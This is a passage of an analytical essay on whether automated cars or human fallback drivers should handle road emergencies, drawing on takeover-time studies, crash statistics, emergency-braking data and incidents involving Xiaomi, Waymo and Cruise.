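| 60 m (2 s) | 0.3 s | 51 m | Impact at 9 m/s (33 km/h) |
| 60 m (2 s) | 1.5 s | 15 m | Impact at 26 m/s (92 km/h) |
| 60 m (2 s) | 2.5 s | None | Impact at 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| 300 m (10 s) | 2.5 s | 225 m | Stops with 169 m to spare |
| 300 m (10 s) | 8 s | 60 m | Stops with 4 m to spare |

The three response times are illustrative and represent, in order, a fast automated system, an attentive driver and someone who was not driving. The car needs about 56 metres to stop, so to avoid an obstacle 60 metres ahead it must start braking within an eighth of a second, and none of the three responses is that fast. A faster response still makes the crash less severe. Crash energy depends on the square of the speed, and the car hits with 9 per cent of its original energy after the fastest response and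 73 per cent after a response in 1.5 seconds.

Even an ideal alert would not bring a person's response time close to the fastest. Zhang and colleagues' model predicts an average takeover time of about 1.2 seconds in the best case, when a supervising driver has nothing else to look at, has no other traffic to consider, and gets both a sound and a vibration in an urgent situation. With that delay, the car would hit the obstacle at 23 metres per second, or 83 km/h. Swerving might avoid the collision, but that requires a free lane and time to check that it is free.

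With ten seconds of warning, taking over becomes fairly easy. A driver who responds after 2.5 seconds can stop by braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, or can look in the mirrors and change lanes. Even a driver who takes 8 seconds can stop in time by braking hard. Ten seconds is probably enough for almost anyone who is awake and sober, although some drivers will not yet be steering well.

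However, at this speed the car must identify an obstacle from 300 metres away to give a ten-second warning. That is possible for the end of a motorway or for roadworks on an up-to-date map, but not for a broken-down car hidden behind a van.

### A handover with seconds to spare

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric car, was on an expressway in Anhui province using Navigate on Autopilot, an assistance system that a driver must supervise. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into the opposite carriageway. The car hit a concrete barrier, and three university students died. Xiaomi published a log of the trip, which CarNewsChina reproduces in *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025).

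| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver's assistance system is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car issues a mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | The car asks the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and requests deceleration |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31 per cent |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree to the right and the brake pedal at 38 per cent |
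| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

The driver took over quickly by the usual definition, passing the thresholds for both steering and braking about a second after the warning, much sooner than the average in most experiments. But the car was still travelling at about 97 km/h when it hit the barrier, according to Shine, a Shanghai news outlet. The driver pressed the brake pedal less than halfway, which fits the evidence that people often brake too weakly in an emergency. It is unclear from the log whether the driver had been watching the road, because the last reminder came almost eight minutes before the crash.

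The log also doesn't show why the car did not brake harder itself. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h. It covered very roughly 60 to 120 metres between the warning and the impact; the range is wide because the log gives times only to the second. Full braking from the moment of the warning would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. This assumes that the system had already detected the obstacle with enough confidence to brake hard, which the log doesn't establish. Xiaomi also had an interest in how people understood the crash. The authorities in the city of Tongling set up a special team to investigate, as Jiemian reported in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*.

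In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to test driver-assistance features rigorously and not to exaggerate them in advertising, according to Caixin Global's *Xiaomi Recalls 117,000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver Assistance Safety Risks* (2025). In September the ministry published draft mandatory safety standards for such systems. Two days later the market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 SU7s for a software update. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* reports that the regulator attributed the recall to defects in how the cars recognised, warned of and handled some extreme situations with Navigate on Autopilot switched on.

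The regulator also said that these defects could make a collision more likely if the driver did not intervene promptly. According to Xiaomi's own log, the driver in Anhui did intervene promptly, at most a few seconds before the car reached the barrier. The recall notice does not establish what caused that crash in March.

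## If a car is trusted with ordinary driving, should it be trusted with emergencies?

If people usually can't take over within a few seconds, the car has to respond to sudden emergencies by itself. Some people regret this but accept it as necessary. Others don't see it as a drawback, because they think a car fit for ordinary driving is also fit for emergencies.

### Emergencies as driving with less margin

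An automated car on a motorway constantly measures its distance from other vehicles, predicts what they will do and adjusts its speed. The closer a stationary obstacle is, the harder the car must brake. At 100 km/h, an obstacle 300 metres away requires gentle braking at 1.3 metres per second squared. At 150 metres the car needs 2.6, and in the woman's case it needs 6.9. Only the last case counts as an imminent risk under United Nations rules, but the car does the same job in all three, with the same calculation, sensors and brakes.

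The argument then runs as follows.

1. A car fit for ordinary driving can detect obstacles, predict how they will move, and brake or steer to avoid them.
2. A sudden emergency requires the same abilities with less time and distance to spare.
3. People lose more than computers do when time is short.

Therefore a sudden emergency is the worst moment to replace the car with a person.

The experiments on reaction and takeover times support the third premise. Times Higher Education's *Kant is my co-driver* notes that many people want to be able to overrule the computer just before a crash, when panic and too much information make them least reliable. Bainbridge argued that people can't check a computer's decisions in real time, so they would also be overruling it on a hunch.

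The second premise is true of some emergencies, such as a car in front braking hard. But other emergencies happen because something unusual has appeared, such as a lorry lying on its side or a loose wheel rolling across the road. The car may fail to recognise what it sees, however fast it computes. In ordinary driving it can nearly always slow down safely if in doubt, but in an emergency it may have no safe option. So we need evidence of how the car handles emergencies before we trust it with them.

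### What a safe record shows

A record without serious crashes seems to be evidence of this kind only if it is very long, because such crashes are rare. Suppose fatal crashes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. A car with no fatal crash in n miles therefore has a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n on its rate. At any higher rate, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record.

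To show that it matches a human rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a car would need to drive about 250 million miles (400 million kilometres) without a fatal crash. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives the American rate as 1.19 in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the car would need about 272 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Driving that far without a death would show only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it would have to drive to meet stricter standards.

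| What the record should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (no failures at all) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row comes from the formula

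n = λ₁ ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the car's. The first number limits the risk of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5 per cent, and the second gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the difference between the two rates is squared, the distance depends heavily on how good the car is. If the car halved the death rate, the formula would give about 1.1 billion miles instead of 11 billion, although it is only approximate with so few deaths.

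Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. This is almost exactly the distance that the rule of 3/n requires at the 2025 death rate. However, Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of one and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes crashes that drivers didn't cause.

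One fatal crash raises the upper bound on the fatal crash rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, which is 1.75 per 100 million miles over Waymo's total distance. The best estimate, at one crash in 271 million miles, would be about a third of the human death rate. The record is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out that the cars are as deadly as human drivers or somewhat deadlier. The human rate also covers motorways, country roads and snow, while Waymo's record comes from a few American urban areas where it almost never snows, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out.

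Injuries are a more practical test. They are about 70 times as common as deaths, and Waymo has already driven more than the 161 million miles in the table. But to infer anything about deaths from injuries, we have to assume that whatever reduces injuries also reduces deaths. This seems likely if the car avoids both by braking earlier, but less likely if the remaining deaths come from strange situations that the car misunderstands.

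If a person was ready to take over, the car's driving record measures how well the two did together, and it may leave out the emergencies in which the car would have failed. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always tested their cars with trained operators and worked out afterwards what would have happened without them. We may therefore learn less about emergencies from a billion miles of supervised driving than from a hundred million miles without a driver.

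### Rare kinds of emergency

Even a long record of driverless travel contains few emergencies of any one kind. If there were a thousand kinds of emergency, and each occurred once in a billion miles on average, a fleet that drove 271 million miles would face about 271 emergencies but would never encounter roughly three quarters of the kinds.

The 271 emergencies are a random sample of those that happen on the roads, so if the cars came through all of them safely, we could be 95 per cent confident that they fail in at most about 1.1 per cent of such emergencies (3/271). That record would be a reason to trust the cars in emergencies nobody has seen yet, as long as those emergencies come from the same mix. But it doesn't show that a car would cope with a particular kind, such as an overturned tanker, and it becomes less relevant when the fleet moves to a snowy city.

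A driving record also becomes less relevant when the software changes. Waymo's total mileage goes back to 2019, and some of those miles were driven by software the company no longer uses. Manufacturers' changes usually improve the software, but a change that helps in many ordinary situations may introduce a fault in a rare one.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only the miles a car has driven. No company would put a car on the road without first taking many precautions, so the contributor's research group asks how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

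Suppose a car's death rate is either half or twice the human rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles. If engineers start by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the car has the higher rate, 100 million miles without a fatal crash reduces that chance to about 2 per cent. If they start at 50 per cent, the same record reduces it to about 16 per cent. Good tests before release can therefore replace a lot of driving. But someone who distrusts the tests can reasonably remain unconvinced by the same driving record, and the contributor accepts that strong claims about safety are still hard to prove.

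### The cases that the car hands over

Even if the car handles emergencies better than people on average, it shouldn't necessarily handle all of them, because it would hand over only the ones that are hardest for it.

In an example with invented numbers, a car faces 1,000 emergencies. It handles 970 safely and signals for help in the other 30. Without help, it would prevent harm in 12 of those 30.

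| Who acts in the 30 hard cases | Harm prevented in those 30 | Harm prevented in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The car | 12 | 982 |
| A surprised person who does badly | 9 | 979 |
| A surprised person who does well | 18 | 988 |

Suppose an attentive human driver would prevent harm in 900 of the 1,000 cases. The car does far better than that overall, but we can't use that to choose a row. Handing over is worthwhile only if the person would prevent harm in more than 40 per cent of the cases the car hands over.

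Whether a person or the car would do better depends on the emergency. Some things that confuse a car are easy for people, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. A person with ten seconds to look might well handle these cases better than the car. Other cases are hard for everyone, like an obstacle that appears two seconds ahead on a wet road. The takeover experiments suggest that a surprised person would do worse than the car in these cases. So the car should probably handle sudden emergencies, but because the person has too little time rather than because the car drives better on average.

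The example also assumes that the car can detect when it needs help. An error that the system doesn't detect triggers no request. In Tempe, Uber's system went on making such an error until about a second before the crash. Suppose that in 20 of the 970 cases the car crashes because of an error it doesn't detect. A standby driver can't help in any of those cases, because she gets no alert. These 20 cases matter more than the 30 requests, where even a person who does well prevents harm in only 6 more cases than the car.

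A supervising driver could catch some of the 20 hidden errors, but she might also intervene when the car was right. If she caused crashes in just 1 per cent of the 950 cases that the car would have handled safely, that would add nine or ten crashes, and she would have to catch about half of the hidden errors to make up for them. Human fallback is therefore least useful when the car is confidently wrong, which is probably the kind of failure people fear most.

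### When a car isn't fit for emergencies

If fitness for ordinary driving implies fitness for emergencies, then a car unfit for emergencies is also unfit for ordinary driving. A sceptic can therefore accept the inference from ordinary driving to emergencies, point to an emergency that the car handles badly, and conclude that it shouldn't be driving at all.

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, think it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers. They also doubt that anyone can separate ordinary driving from emergencies. At high speed, a child may run out, a deer may step into the road, or an oncoming driver may have a heart attack, and each requires a decision within a fraction of a second. The United States had about 256,000 crashes involving wildlife in 2000. With enough cars on the road, even very rare situations are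 bound to occur.

But if "fit" means able to prevent harm every time, the sceptic's argument would rule out human drivers too. Many of the drivers in Mazzae and colleagues' experiment hit the foam car, and we don't take away people's licences for that. Fitness has to be judged by comparison, and the right comparison depends on the decision being made.

Once an emergency has begun, we should compare the car with the person who would take over, but when we decide whether to allow the car on the road, we should compare it with the driver it replaces, who is usually already watching. Suppose the car prevents harm in 60 per cent of emergencies, a surprised person taking over in 40 per cent, and an attentive driver in 70 per cent. The car should then keep control in an emergency, even though an attentive driver would have been more likely to prevent harm.

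Even this wouldn't show that the car is too dangerous to use, because it might get into fewer emergencies than a human driver. If it leaves longer gaps and never speeds, it might face 70 emergencies where a human driver faces 100. It would then fail in 28 and the driver in 30. A car can be somewhat worse than people in emergencies and still be safer overall, so the link between ordinary driving and emergencies isn't strict in either direction.

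A company can also respond to a weakness by limiting where its cars drive. In May 2026 Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Official data showed no incidents in Phoenix involving Waymo cars and motorway construction, according to *Data*. Waymo applied the sceptic's reasoning to one type of road when it stopped ordinary motorway driving because of one unusual situation. This is more sensible than banning the cars or asking passengers to take over near the roadworks.

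### Human drivers as drunk robots

The argument for the machine also assumes that the choice should depend on which driver does less harm. Sparrow and Howard defend a strong version of this. People may arguably risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others. We accept the danger of ordinary driving because we need transport, but we forbid drunk driving because it adds unnecessary danger. Once a driverless car poses less risk to others than a human driver does, they argue, anyone who takes the wheel adds unnecessary danger in the same way. They conclude that human driving should then be illegal, although they expect a long transition because people keep their cars for about ten years.

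They leave the comparison with drunk driving fairly undeveloped, but Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, supply a principle to support it: if two ways of reaching the same end are about equally available, effective and burdensome, we must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk. They think the best explanation of why drunk driving is wrong is a slightly stronger principle, which requires us to choose the safer way even if it is modestly more burdensome. The pleasure of driving doesn't justify the extra risk any more than the pleasure of drinking does, and people who enjoy driving can still use a race track.

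The principle is plausible for large differences in risk, but Bhargava and Berkey would count even an extra 5 or 10 per cent as significant. By that standard, it might also be wrong to buy a heavy car when a lighter one would do, or to drive slightly faster than necessary. They could accept this, and they do think we take the risks of driving too lightly. But then the analogy with drunk driving would be somewhat weaker, because most people who condemn drunk driving don't condemn heavy cars.

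The conclusion is also more compatible with human fallback than it first appears. Bhargava and Berkey consider only Level 5 cars, which never need a human driver. A woman who takes the wheel because her Level 3 car has prompted her to isn't choosing a riskier way to travel if the car would do worse alone. The drunk-robot argument does apply to her if she grabs the wheel from a car that would have done better, and to a manufacturer who makes her take over in an emergency that the car handles better than she does. Sparrow and Howard expect courts to hold such drivers and manufacturers liable.

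### Whether it matters that different people die

Another objection is that automated cars could reduce total deaths but still kill people who would have lived without them. Lin imagines that the cars cut America's yearly road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000, perhaps by saving 20,000 people and causing 4,000 new deaths. Lin finds this exchange of victims troubling.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin take the worry seriously because they don't think a liberal state may sacrifice some people's basic rights for the benefit of others. But they deny that automated cars do this. They judge the decision by each person's risk when it is made, not by who later dies. If someone flies from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than going by boat, the choice was in his interest even if the plane crashes. Similarly, a modern glued-in windscreen may delay rescuers until a trapped driver bleeds to death, but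 having one was in her interest because it made her safer overall.

This seems right, since otherwise hardly any safety measure would be acceptable. A new speed limit also changes who is at which junction at what time, and so who dies. Human fallback does too, because a person who takes over will save some people the car would have killed and kill some it would have saved. Lin's worry is therefore no reason to prefer the person to the car.

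However, as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin themselves state, the reply holds only if there is no identifiable group whose risk goes up. Careful drivers could be such a group. Sparrow and Howard point out that a small share of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so a car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Suppose 10 drivers in every 100 each cause 7 units of risk and the other 90 each cause 1. The average is 1.6, so a car that causes 1.2 is safer than the average driver but less safe than 90 per cent of drivers.

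Careful drivers could still be safer if everyone switched to automated cars, even cars that drive less safely than they do. Suppose a careful driver faces 1 unit of risk from her own driving and 1.6 from everyone else's, or 2.6 in total. If everyone switches, she faces 1.2 from her own car and 1.2 from the others, or 2.4. But if only she switches, her risk rises to 2.8. The same car can therefore meet the condition or fail it, depending on who else uses one. Sparrow and Howard predict that engineers will get quickly from a car that beats the average driver to one that beats the best, which would solve the problem if they are right.

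Other groups are harder to check, because a good average can hide worse results for some of them. An independent study found that Waymo's cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers overall (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026), but 4 per cent more often in Austin (Clubic). The difference in Austin is small and could be chance, and more crashes need not mean more injuries. But to apply the condition, we need reliable figures for each city and each kind of road user. David Harkey, whose insurance institute carried out the study, has warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously (Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026).

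Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that even lower risk for everyone might not be enough, because it also matters who created the danger. In one example, three men racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop, and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where one man is walking back from lunch. A program that minimises deaths would steer towards the pedestrian. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the three men were reckless and the pedestrian did nothing to create the danger. If the three were marathon runners whom a misleading sign had sent onto an open road, they would be as innocent as the pedestrian, and the driver should save the larger number.

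People are fairly good at telling recklessness from bad luck, and Kauppinen doubts that cars will manage it soon. He therefore suggests that people might have to drive in places with many pedestrians, even if this causes more accidents in total. His reasoning supports having a person drive from the start, since someone who has just looked up from a message has no time to work out whether three strangers were reckless. A car could also protect the man on the footpath by following a simple rule never to steer onto footpaths. It would then do what Kauppinen considers wrong in the case of the marathon runners, but such cases are probably so rare that the extra accidents from human driving would do much more harm.

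## Do automated cars handle emergencies better than people?

A car that never steers onto a footpath can still hit someone by braking too late. Evidence about how cars respond to real emergencies comes from automatic brakes in ordinary cars, simulations of past crashes, the crash rates of driverless cars and investigations of single events. Almost all of it compares cars with people who were already driving. The woman reading her message on the motorway would probably do worse than most of those people, so a car that does as well as they do should respond better than she would.

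### Emergency braking in ordinary cars

Millions of cars already have automatic emergency braking, which detects a likely collision with the vehicle ahead and applies the brakes by itself. This is the reverse of human fallback, because a person does the ordinary driving and a machine intervenes at the last moment.

The largest field data come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, which linked equipment records for 98 million cars with police crash reports from 16 states. In PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1 per cent less often than cars without it (95 per cent confidence interval 48.5 to 49.7). For crashes with a death or serious injury, the reduction was 41.8 per cent (36.2 to 46.9).

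PARTS did not know how far each car had driven, so it compared rear-end crashes with control crashes, a type that emergency braking should not affect. The basic calculation is

effectiveness = 1 − (R₁ / C₁) / (R₀ / C₀)

where R is the number of rear-end crashes, C is the number of control crashes, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without the system. Suppose cars without it have 100 rear-end crashes for every 200 control crashes, and cars with it have 51. The system's effectiveness is then 49 per cent. PARTS also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

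Every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so some of the benefit probably came from drivers who heard the alarm and braked. PARTS knew which cars had left the factory with emergency braking, but not whether it was switched on or had acted. The study therefore shows that a person with a machine as backup does much better than a person alone, at least when the danger is a vehicle ahead.

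Systems that also brake for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes injuring them by only 8.5 per cent (3.6 to 13.2). Older track tests also suggest that success depends on the type of conflict. According to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2022), four cars avoided a rear-end collision in 17 of 20 runs at 48 km/h but in only about 30 per cent of runs at 64 km/h. They never avoided a vehicle that turned in front of them or crossed their path. A later American rule, described in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires cars to avoid a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian in track tests, some at up to 100 km/h.

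The reductions PARTS measured leave out most of the harm from false alarms, because they cover only crashes in which the equipped car hit something, not those in which another car hit it from behind.

Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018), in *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, recorded data from 1,021 Cadillacs from model year 2015 for a year. The cars' crash avoidance systems intervened about once every 10,000 miles (16,000 km), and more than half of these interventions happened at walking or jogging speeds and lasted less than a tenth of a second. Longer interventions at higher speeds happened about once every 32,000 miles. These figures include necessary and unnecessary braking. To find unnecessary cases, the researchers checked whether different cars had braked at the same spot, as they might if a sign or bridge confused the sensors. They found no such spot.

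That is reassuring about those Cadillacs, but their automatic braking was usually light. To prevent crashes at higher speeds, a system has to brake earlier and harder, often on less certain evidence. In Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024), carmakers predicted more false alarms under the new American rule. At the time, NHTSA was investigating braking problems in 3 million Hondas, with 50 reported injuries.

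A rate of false braking for current cars would be more useful, but it is hard to measure because when a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been pointless. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) notes that test engineers often have to rely on their own judgement to tell these cases apart. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a system whose developers avoided part of the problem by running it for its first 10 million kilometres without connecting it to the brakes. The system logged when it would have braked, and experts checked every case twice. They could see what happened without automatic braking, though if the driver braked in time, there would still be some doubt about whether the system needed to.

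### A model driver who never looks away

Simulations can test a whole driving system in emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage. In 2021 Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's system in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reported that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the initiator, the driver whose surprising action started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the responder, the driver who had to react.

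Only the second figure is about handling emergencies. If a driver causes a crash by speeding through a red light, a system that stops at red lights would not have caused it, even with slow reactions.

These tests also include only emergencies that ended in a death, so they leave out those where a human driver braked or swerved successfully. The system might have failed in some of those. Waymo partly addressed this by comparing its system with NIEON, a model of a good human driver who is "non-impaired" with "eyes on the conflict".

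Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how the model works. Its response time is a straight-line function,

t = a + bT

where T is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. A car that suddenly pulls out gives a small T and a fast response, while one that drifts slowly across the lane gives a larger T and a slower response. Waymo's researchers fitted the line to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. They can make the model driver quicker by lowering a, and they do so for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, where they want a stricter test.

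Waymo then tests three manoeuvres for the model driver (braking only, swerving left and swerving right) and keeps whichever turns out best. So the model driver never swerves the wrong way, unlike real drivers, who have to guess. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives this well all the time, because everyone looks away from the road now and then.

In a 2022 study of reconstructed fatal crashes, a model of an attentive, sober driver, used in place of the driver who had to respond, avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and prevented 84 per cent of the risk of serious injury. Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent of the collisions and prevented 93 per cent of the risk. An attentive, sober person could therefore have prevented most of the harm, and the system's further advantage is fairly small by comparison. But a person who first has to put down a phone would lose much of what the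 model driver gains by watching the road.

Kusano and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 13,000 simulated scenarios before Waymo started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Almost half involved a possible collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The scenarios included a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd, a scooter rider leaving a crosswalk and someone jumping from the back of a delivery truck. The system passed the test, which required it to do at least as well as the model driver in each of 35 groups of scenarios, but not in every individual scenario.

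Waymo's own staff built the model, chose the scenarios and ran the tests. Some of their choices made the test harder for the system, such as letting the model driver pick the best manoeuvre with hindsight. They also repeated about 70 scenarios on a track and found that the simulation did not understate collisions. But outsiders cannot rerun the tests without Waymo's software. The tests also leave out sensor failures and any second crash the car might cause by stopping or swerving.

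The most informative result on unfamiliar emergencies may come from a check Kusano and colleagues made of their own scenario library. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the system was the responder, based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road. A quarter (106) had no counterpart in the library. Many involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers had not thought of. The engineers added the missing scenarios, but there were presumably others their test cars had not yet encountered.

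### Crash rates without a driver

Waymo compares its crashes over its 271.3 million driverless miles with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from Waymo's published figures. The intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
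| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (85 to 97) |

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the difference. But a low crash rate mixes two abilities, which a simple formula separates:

r = e × p

The number of crashes per mile, r, equals the number of emergencies per mile, e, times the probability that an emergency ends in a crash, p. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 18 per cent of the human rate. If its cars get into half as many emergencies per mile as human drivers do, their p is about 36 per cent of the human figure, so they handle emergencies much better. If they get into 18 per cent as many, they handle them no better than people. Nobody can measure e directly, because people rarely report an emergency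 that didn't end in a crash.

The types of crash Waymo's cars avoided give some clues about whether safe driving or fast reactions helped more. The cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 72. That probably reflects safe driving more than fast reactions, since people often leave the road because they are drunk, tired or speeding. At junctions, the cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. Both abilities could matter there, since a car can avoid crashes by stopping at red lights and by braking for other drivers who run them.

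The advantage is smaller where other drivers are more likely to start the emergency. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Front-to-rear crashes with injuries fell by 48 per cent, much less than the total. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of these another driver presumably ran into its car from behind, which the car can do little to prevent however fast it reacts.

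*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all driverless companies in 2021–2024, a method that requires no mileage figures, and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's. However, it looks only at crashes that happened, so it too cannot distinguish avoiding emergencies from handling them.

The size of the reduction also depends on whom Waymo compares its cars with. Its benchmark is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, including people who are drunk or texting. The benchmark excludes motorways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, but does not adjust for the time of day. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more relevant to skill in emergencies, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

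Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower, compared with 82 per cent lower with the correction.

Newer safety features in human-driven cars explain little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises insurance claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent rarer than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent rarer than for people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo collaborated on that study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it was not fully independent. The insurance institute study that found 68 per cent fewer crashes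 also favours automated cars, though it measured crashes in general.

The journalist Andrew Hawkins reported in 2026 that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. One possible gap is that Waymo classifies a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and some reports arrive too late to be included. Each missing crash affects the result because there are so few serious ones, but even if Waymo had missed three, bringing the total to six, the reduction would still be 90 per cent.

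Waymo accepts that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, which is consistent with the calculation of the miles needed. For now, it counts deaths only together with injuries.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. But according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a junction and hurried across the road between that vehicle and the next. She had minor injuries.

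Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 27 km/h (17 mph) to under 10 km/h (6 mph) before hitting her. It claimed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h (14 mph). If so, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driver.

The claim is plausible. If both the car and the person brake at 8 metres per second squared, Waymo's figures imply that the person starts braking only about a quarter of a second later than the car. Real drivers often start braking even later.

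The main objection is that a careful person would have been driving more slowly. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child, And Now The NHTSA Is Involved* argues that a human driver would know that children behave unpredictably and that a double-parked SUV can hide them. Federal investigators also looked into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school zone at that time of day, according to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*.

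Waymo's own figures show how much a lower speed would have helped. The distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it completely from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

or about 26 km/h. So the car would probably not have touched the child if it had been going just 1 or 2 km/h slower. On the same assumptions, the human driver in Waymo's comparison would have stopped in time from about 19 km/h (12 mph). A person who slowed down by 8 km/h on seeing the school and the parked cars could therefore have done better than the Waymo car, despite slower reactions.

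Waymo's comparison cannot settle whether its car drove well, because it compares reactions from the same approach speed, and the critics question that speed. The criticism doesn't show that most people would have slowed down. Designers could teach the car to slow down in such places, which would combine a careful driver's caution with faster braking.

### A woman under a car in San Francisco

In another crash, caution beforehand would have made less difference to the worst part. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and fled. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but ran her over and stopped. Its system mistook the impact of running her over for a collision with the side of the car, so it tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.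 She was severely injured.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Here the car carried out a normally reasonable minimal risk manoeuvre, but it had misclassified the situation. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some impact had occurred and checked before driving on.

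In 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging. Waymo's crash statistics rely on reports that companies must file under the same federal order. Cruise's conduct is a good reason for independent investigators to check the companies' accounts, though it is not evidence that Waymo's reports are false.

### Cases from the autumn of 2026

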